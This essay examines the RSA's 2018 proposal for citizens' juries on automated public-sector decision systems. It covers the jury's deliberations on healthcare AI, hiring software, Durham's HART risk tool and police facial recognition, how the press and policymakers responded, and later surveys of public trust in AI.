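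In the invented bail example, the justice ministry publishes an assessment before any court uses the tool. The assessment describes the data, the error rates in each neighbourhood and the judge's role. Lawyers and campaigners send in comments as usual. The ministry also recruits 28 citizens, who spend several days questioning the developer, a judge, a defence lawyer, a victim of crime and someone a court wrongly kept in jail.

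The jurors learn that the tool wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless defendants in one neighbourhood and 7.5 per cent in the other. Some think this rules the tool out, while others point out that judges working alone may do worse. They eventually agree to its use on three conditions. Judges may use a low score as a reason to release someone but may not use a high score as a reason to jail them, defendants may see and correct their data, and an independent auditor must publish the error rates every year. The ministry then replies publicly to each condition.

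A jury at this stage can still influence the design, but it has to guess how judges will behave once they have the scores. Balaram and colleagues envisaged two further phases: technical checks on the data and model, and monitoring once the system is in use. They did not propose that the jury return for either, although evidence from these phases might change its mind.

### Objections

One objection is that a few dozen people cannot speak for the country. Balaram and colleagues replied that representation differs from representativeness, since jurors can consider their community's interests without being a statistical sample of it. This answer is fair if the jury produces reasons and conditions that others can examine, but weaker if it produces a verdict. If the country were evenly divided over the bail tool, a random group of 28 would still split at least 18 to 10, in either direction, nearly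 one time in five. The definition of ethical AI refers to "the public's values", and a single jury cannot reliably establish what those are.

A jury's recommendations may also have no effect. Balaram and colleagues wrote that the organisation convening the jury does not commit to acting on them. They expected bodies with the relevant authority to act, and if none did, the convenor would explain why to the jurors and still publicise the findings. A charity such as the RSA can hardly promise more. But under the recommendation, the public body introducing the system might convene the jury itself, and it could promise in advance to delay the system if the jurors rejected it. Balaram and colleagues did not ask for such a promise, yet they placed citizens' juries on the top two rungs of their five-rung ladder of participation, "collaborating" and "empowering".

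This uncertainty about power also affects the project's purpose. In places, Balaram and colleagues wanted a radical overhaul of how institutions "include and devolve power to citizens", and the project page, RSA's *Forum for ethical AI*, described ordinary citizens as "virtually excluded" from the debate. Elsewhere they aimed to win support. They would judge their own jury partly by whether it improved the governance of a system "and/or increase[d] the extent of public consent or active support". These aims conflict if, for example, a jury rejects the bail tool, because it would then have exercised power without producing consent. It is also unclear whether a jury would reassure the millions of people who were not on it and may never hear of it.

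The RSA's own jury was also a poor test of the recommendation because it would not show how a public body responds when citizens reject something it has already paid for. The words "if any" in the jury's question allowed the answer "none", but Balaram and colleagues also wrote that the jurors would not be "weighing in on whether these systems should be used" and would consider what regulators could do to make the systems transparent, fair and accountable. Perhaps the jurors could reject a kind of use in principle but would not rule on any actual system, though Balaram and colleagues did not explain this.

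### What the press reported

Journalists were more interested in the poll than in the proposal. Hamill opened his *Metro* story with the warning of a popular backlash and then turned to the fear of a "computer says no" culture, a phrase Leonard had used in March as the title of an RSA blog post. SBS in Australia ran almost the same wording, which suggests both stories drew on the same agency text.

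The Scottish politics magazine *Holyrood* focused on government. Trendall (2018), in *Lack of public support for artificial intelligence risks ‘concerted backlash’*, led with majority opposition to automated decisions in criminal justice, immigration and social support. The phrase "concerted backlash" came from Matthew Taylor's foreword, which described it as the worst case. The article also included the figure for public engagement, which the report's main text left out.

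Public Finance's *UK citizens uneasy about artificial intelligence in public sector* (2018) and UKAuthority's *Poll shows public discomfort with AI in public services* (2018) reported that most people were uncomfortable with AI in public services. The poll's general question about comfort could not support that claim, although the answers to its separate questions on opposition were consistent with it for several services.

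Verdict led with the public's limited understanding and lack of trust, although YouGov had not asked about trust. It still gave the fullest account of the report's argument, including the need for citizens to resolve trade-offs such as privacy against security. Public Finance also reported the call for dialogue. Verdict, Public Finance and Trendall all left out the planned citizens' jury and DeepMind's funding, and none of them questioned the poll's method or asked whether the recommendation would work.

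### Influence on policy

Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) made the most direct use of the report. The paper, which came out of the charity's roundtables with DeepMind, repeated the RSA's three topics and suggested that they could apply across AI. It was not an independent endorsement, because one of its two authors, Simon Burall, was the chair of the RSA's advisory board, and its contributors included an RSA employee and Diane Beddoes, who had led the jury's sessions.

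Involve usefully criticised exercises such as the RSA's as "one off moments" that were hard to build on and had little effect on policy, because few people in the wider debate noticed them. It called for sustained engagement on specific uses of AI, and its questions for the public included whether a technology should be deployed at all.

Citations of the 2018 report in Parliament and government publications are hard to find, and there may be none. Balaram and colleagues had hoped to inform the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's new advisory body, which went on to do its own research. CDEI (2020) described a two-day deliberation with more than 140 people about how online platforms target content at their users. For its review of bias, the centre commissioned a poll from Deltapoll and ran an experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team (CDEI, *Overview of our review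 into bias in algorithmic decision making*, 2020). The centre evidently saw value in deliberation, but nothing shows that it got the idea from the RSA, and the method was already well established.

In October 2023 a member of the House of Lords asked in a written question what role citizens' assemblies might play in government plans for AI. An advocate of such assemblies wrote in City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan* that a minister had pointed to written consultations, each with a little over 400 responses. These were close to the kind of engagement the RSA had wanted to improve on.

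Progress on impact assessments was slow too. Six years after the RSA's recommendation, a legal duty to complete them was still a proposal. In September 2024 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill that would require public authorities to complete them for automated decision systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). Such a duty would have given the RSA's juries a regular place.

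The innovation charity Nesta has since come closer to the recommendation without such a law. In December 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) covered Nesta's "social readiness" label. For the label, more than 100 representative members of the public deliberate on a specific tool for public services and assess whether it is socially acceptable. The first tools to go through the process were Consult, which helps officials analyse consultation responses, and Magic Notes, which helps social workers take notes and write reports. Nesta's larger groups reduce the problem of small numbers and, unlike the RSA's jury, judge actual products. But both tools mainly help staff with paperwork, and neither is nearly as contentious as software that helps a judge decide on bail.

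## The citizens' jury and later surveys, 2018 to 2026

The RSA asked its citizens' jury when it is appropriate to use an automated decision system. The jury first met on 12 and 13 May 2018, more than two weeks before the report that explained the jury came out, then again on 2 June and finally on 13 October. Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales took part. A market research company recruited them to roughly reflect the population in gender, age and social background, and the RSA paid each of them £355 for attending every session, plus travel and accommodation. They questioned 24 expert witnesses.

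The RSA also aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with positive, neutral and negative attitudes to technology. This balance helps discussion, but it makes the jury hard to compare with the YouGov poll, in which opponents outnumbered supporters for every use. A group with as many enthusiasts as sceptics may have started out more favourable to automated decisions than the public.

### Healthcare, hiring and the police

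Jurors were most positive about the use of AI in the NHS. Johan Ordish of the PHG Foundation, a health policy body at Cambridge, gave them examples including InnerEye, which marks out anatomy on CT scans to help doctors find and treat tumours. They liked most of his examples, but not the automated sorting of calls to the NHS 111 helpline. The RSA attributed their enthusiasm to trust in the NHS and sympathy for its shortage of money and staff.

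In a later session, the organisers presented a harder case, a hypothetical system that predicts whether a patient would benefit from a treatment. Jurors were more divided, because some patients might lose out, and they wanted an empathetic person to deliver the decision face to face. The poll's healthcare question, about what treatments to prescribe, is closer to this case than to InnerEye. The difference between the jurors' warmth and the 48 per cent opposition in the poll may therefore be due more to the examples than to deliberation. The RSA's 2019 press release, *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, left out the warmth and reported only the worry that AI lacks the emotional depth to deal with patients.

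Jurors had mixed views on recruitment. An employment lawyer described software that scores video interviews by comparing a candidate's voice and expressions with those of existing employees. Jurors doubted the science behind it, and one asked whether a mostly white and male company would end up favouring white men. They were more open to automated help with pay rises and promotions. One woman preferred it because she believed her employer was discriminating against her over her age. The lawyer pointed out that a system for choosing whom to promote could also indicate whom to dismiss.

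For criminal justice, jurors examined Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorts arrested people into three groups by their predicted risk of reoffending. HART is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past cases. Most of its inputs concern past offences, but they also include a count of items of police intelligence. People in the moderate-risk group are eligible for the Checkpoint programme, in which they sign a four-month contract with the police instead of facing prosecution and can avoid a conviction if they keep to it. A custody officer sees the risk rating but makes the final decision.

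The jurors had mixed views of HART. Like the tool's critics, they worried about its use of postcodes, and they debated whether an accuracy of 62 per cent was good enough. That figure does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. If HART wrongly rates a moderate-risk man as high-risk, he may lose his chance to avoid a criminal record, whereas the opposite mistake could put a dangerous man on a programme not meant for him. The RSA thought jurors were slightly more open to HART than to facial recognition because it seemed preventive rather than punitive, though a man wrongly rated high-risk would be unlikely to see it that way.

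The jurors distrusted police facial recognition most. According to the RSA, South Wales Police's system had produced more than 2,400 false matches in 15 deployments, or 91 per cent of its matches. That percentage is of the people the system flagged, not of everyone it scanned. The jurors' main concern was that the police were institutionally racist and would use any such system in a racist way, so greater accuracy would not have satisfied them. They also asked why the police should scan innocent people at all.

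### The two workshops

The RSA held two separate workshops on facial recognition for young people, mainly men, from ethnic minorities, because the police were disproportionately likely to use the technology on them. A jury that roughly mirrors the population contains only a few such people, and the RSA thought the larger group would drown out their experiences. Adam Elliott-Cooper, who had worked with community groups that monitor the police, helped to design the sessions so that participants could talk among their peers. The first was at Goldsmiths in November 2018 and the second at Hackney Community College in February 2019. Each lasted two to two and a half hours, and just over 20 people took part across the two.

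Most of the participants' encounters with the police had been bad, and several thought the police should not use the technology unless it was perfect. One said it is easy to accept 70 per cent accuracy "if you're never at risk of being stopped and searched". But a couple of participants thought a fully accurate system might be fairer than an officer, because it would screen everyone the same way. One of them argued that AI has no feelings and that feelings lead to discrimination, whereas in the poll AI's lack of empathy was the most common worry. Other participants replied that a biased institution would still decide whose faces went into the database.

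This is a problem for the recommendation to put a jury inside each impact assessment, because the people most exposed to a system will usually be a small minority of its jury. In the 2018 report, the RSA planned to test the jury's conclusions in the workshops before a final event in October. Both workshops took place after that event, so the jurors could not reconsider their conclusions in light of what the young people said.

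### The jury's conditions

The jurors answered the set question with a list of conditions, which the RSA arranged by stage:

- **Design:** The training data should be unbiased and include enough people from minority groups. Organisations should collect no more data than the system needs, and anonymise what they share.
- **Creation:** Law and policy should make clear who is responsible for testing and monitoring. Independent outsiders should audit the system.
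- **Use:** Organisations should tell people when they use a system, explain particular decisions and allow appeals. Staff need training, and safeguards should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

Jurors also wanted a human in the loop for significant decisions, with enough freedom to depart from the prediction.

These conditions are sensible, and they show more fully than the poll could what people want from an audit or an explanation. For example, jurors liked the idea of telling a failed job applicant what would have changed the result. But they thought the same kind of explanation could be offensive to a patient who cannot change her illness, or useless to a suspect who cannot change his criminal record. In healthcare, they generally valued accuracy above explanation, as long as the data were sound.

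But the list leaves many of the hardest decisions open, including how accurate HART must be and whether the police should use facial recognition at all. Two of the conditions can also conflict, because an auditor checking whether a system treats ethnic groups equally needs data on ethnicity, which the system itself may not need.

### Did deliberation raise support?

The RSA had promised to survey its jurors, but its 2019 account of the jury contains no before-and-after figures. It gives no vote counts, only phrases such as "some citizens" and "many jurors". The RSA therefore had no published measurement to support its claim to the press that engagement could improve the poll's figures.

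The RSA observed that the process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns" while bringing out more nuanced ones. Jurors tried out Siri, a drawing program and a chapter of Harry Potter written with a predictive keyboard, and some became less afraid of AI when they saw how badly it could do a single task. One juror reported that opinions had converged, while another had "more questions and uncertainty because we learnt more". Opinions can converge on opposition as well as support, and learning more can replace a vague fear with a specific objection.

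Even this evidence came through the organisers, because RSA staff summarised each session. They asked jurors to approve each summary at the start of the next session, but October's session was the last, so jurors could not check its summary this way.

A simple questionnaire would have helped show whether the discussions changed jurors' views. Suppose six jurors had switched to supporting HART and none had switched the other way. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, all six would have moved in the same direction only about once in 32 times, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But something in the news between May and October, rather than the discussions, might still have caused the change.

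Researchers can deal with that problem by also surveying people who do not deliberate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab did so in October 2025 for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, a subject close to the RSA's. It then compared the results with control groups. In an invented example, support for bail software rises from 20 to 35 per cent among participants and from 20 to 24 per cent in the control group. Deliberation would then account for about 11 of the 15 points. The same calculation could show that deliberation reduced support.

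The method also works on a larger scale. In November 2025, Stanford University ran an online forum where 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Participants received balanced information, talked in small groups and asked experts questions.

However, a control group cannot show whether the information was fair, and expert witnesses strongly influence people who are new to a subject. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, encountered this problem with juries it helped to organise in early 2019. These juries covered the same three sectors as the RSA's, and according to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, jurors voted individually after each scenario on how much an explanation mattered. The ICO later acknowledged that emphasising the accuracy of AI and saying too little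 about its limitations may have led jurors to trust the systems and undervalue explanations.

The RSA's jury had similar weaknesses. The two witnesses on HART were Sheena Urwin, who ran it for Durham Constabulary, and Marion Oswald, an academic who had helped create a framework for using such tools. Oswald raised awkward questions about relevance, discrimination and the right to challenge a result, but the RSA names no outright opponent of the tool as a witness. Jurors also heard that experts thought AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away. This probably reassured some of them in 2018, but the claim would be much more contentious now.

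### Surveys after the RSA's poll

Several organisations have since asked larger samples about similar systems. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* reports a mid-2018 survey in which Americans judged whether four specific tools were acceptable. In Britain, the pandemic stopped exams in summer 2020 and regulators used an algorithm to award grades. After a public outcry, the authorities replaced its results with teachers' predictions. BCS, the professional body for computing, then commissioned a poll, and YouGov questioned 2,076 adults within weeks, according to Research Live's *Most UK adults do not trust algorithms*. The headline figure in BCS's *The public don't trust computer algorithms to make decisions about them* was that 53 per cent trusted no organisation to use algorithms to make judgements about them.

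The most thorough of the later British surveys is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute. It covered 3,513 UK adults in November 2024. Respondents came from a panel that the research organisation NatCen had recruited by inviting people at random, and 222 answered by telephone, so the survey reached some people an online poll would miss.

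| Area | Pew Research Center: acceptable, % | BCS: trust the sector's algorithms, % | Ada Lovelace Institute: beneficial, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and justice | 42 (parole risk score) | 11 (police) | 91 (facial recognition) |
| Hiring | 41 (CV screening), 32 (video interviews) | – | – |
| Finance | 31 (personal finance score) | 16 (financial services) | – |
| Welfare | – | 7 (social services) | 47 (eligibility for benefits) |
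| Healthcare | – | 17 (NHS) | 86 (cancer risk from a scan) |

The figures for police and justice range from 11 to 91 per cent, mostly because the questions were different. Someone can call facial recognition beneficial because they think it would help catch criminals, without trusting the police to use it. In the 2024 survey, 39 per cent were also concerned about it, including 57 per cent of Black and 52 per cent of Asian respondents. The RSA's decision to hold separate workshops looks wise given these figures, although its jury's distrust of facial recognition was clearly not typical of the country in 2024.

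Pew's results are closer in subject to the RSA's poll but rank the uses differently. YouGov's respondents were much more favourable to automated decisions in finance than in criminal justice, while Americans found the parole score more acceptable than the finance score. This is probably partly because Pew's finance score drew on many kinds of personal data, not only financial records, and 26 per cent of those who rejected it cited privacy. Pew also offered no middle option, but even among people who took a side in the RSA's poll, only about 17 per cent supported automated help in criminal justice, compared with 43 per cent for Pew's parole score. Results for Pew's two hiring tools differed by 9 points, which is further evidence that the RSA's single question about "the workplace" was too broad.

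Wording had an even clearer effect in two polls reported in CDEI's *Public trust and transparency* (2020). In July 2020, among people who knew that algorithms helped to make decisions about them, only 19 per cent disagreed in principle with the use of a "fair and accurate" one. By October, after the exams crisis, the figure had risen to 23 per cent. BCS's much gloomier result came from a poll taken between these two. Few people will object to an algorithm if the pollster has already told them it is fair and accurate, but the RSA's jurors wanted to find out whether that was true.

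One result has hardly changed since the RSA's poll, in which 64 per cent were uncomfortable with full automation. In November 2024, 63 per cent were not comfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The questions differed, so this is weak evidence of stability, but it gives no sign that people in Britain have grown used to the idea.

The share of people concerned about the use of AI to assess eligibility for benefits rose from 44 per cent in 2022 to 59 per cent in 2024. The two samples differed, so the comparison needs some caution, but 15 points is a large change. Greater familiarity is unlikely to explain the rise, because only 18 per cent had heard of this use in 2024 and there was little sign that awareness had grown.

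### Familiarity and support after 2018

The 2024 survey provides the best evidence on whether people who know about a use are more favourable to it. The researchers subtracted each person's rating for concern from their rating for benefit. They used linear regression to compare people who had heard of a use with people who had not, controlling for age, sex, education, income, ethnicity, digital skills and general attitudes to technology. Those who had heard of a use were more favourable to it in six of the eight cases, including loans and welfare. The exceptions were police facial recognition and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

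This is stronger evidence for the RSA's hunch than anything in its own poll, but it does not show that telling people about a system would make them support it. People may hear about a use because they already like the idea. Graduates were also less favourable than others to most of the uses. Driverless cars were the best-known use, which 93 per cent had heard of, but they also caused the most concern, at 75 per cent.

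The evidence on experience of using AI is similarly mixed. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, 26 per cent of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of people who did not use it. If using AI caused all of that difference, the spread of AI should have made the public much less worried. For example, if weekly users rose from 20 to 50 per cent of the population and everyone else did not use AI, the share who saw a risk would fall from 50 to 41 per cent.

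National opinion has moved the other way. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. Fifty-two per cent thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48 per cent in October 2023, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38 to 34 per cent. If both samples were random and about the same size, the margin of error on each change would be about 3 points, so the shift is probably real but small.

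Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers, concluded that companies are wrong to assume that the people most familiar with a technology will like it most, since even the heaviest users were ambivalent. Generation Z, the youngest adults, used AI more regularly than older people and were confident using it, but most still thought the risks were greater. One respondent quoted in Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* used AI every day and wished it "wasn't a thing". These findings are compatible with the Tony Blair Institute's, because regular users can be less worried than non-users and still have serious doubts.

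Familiarity with chatbots is also a poor guide to opinion on automated decisions, because people can ignore a chatbot's advice, unlike the risk rating given to a suspect in Durham. The King's survey was about AI in general, and neither it nor the 2024 survey repeated the RSA's questions about bail and hiring.
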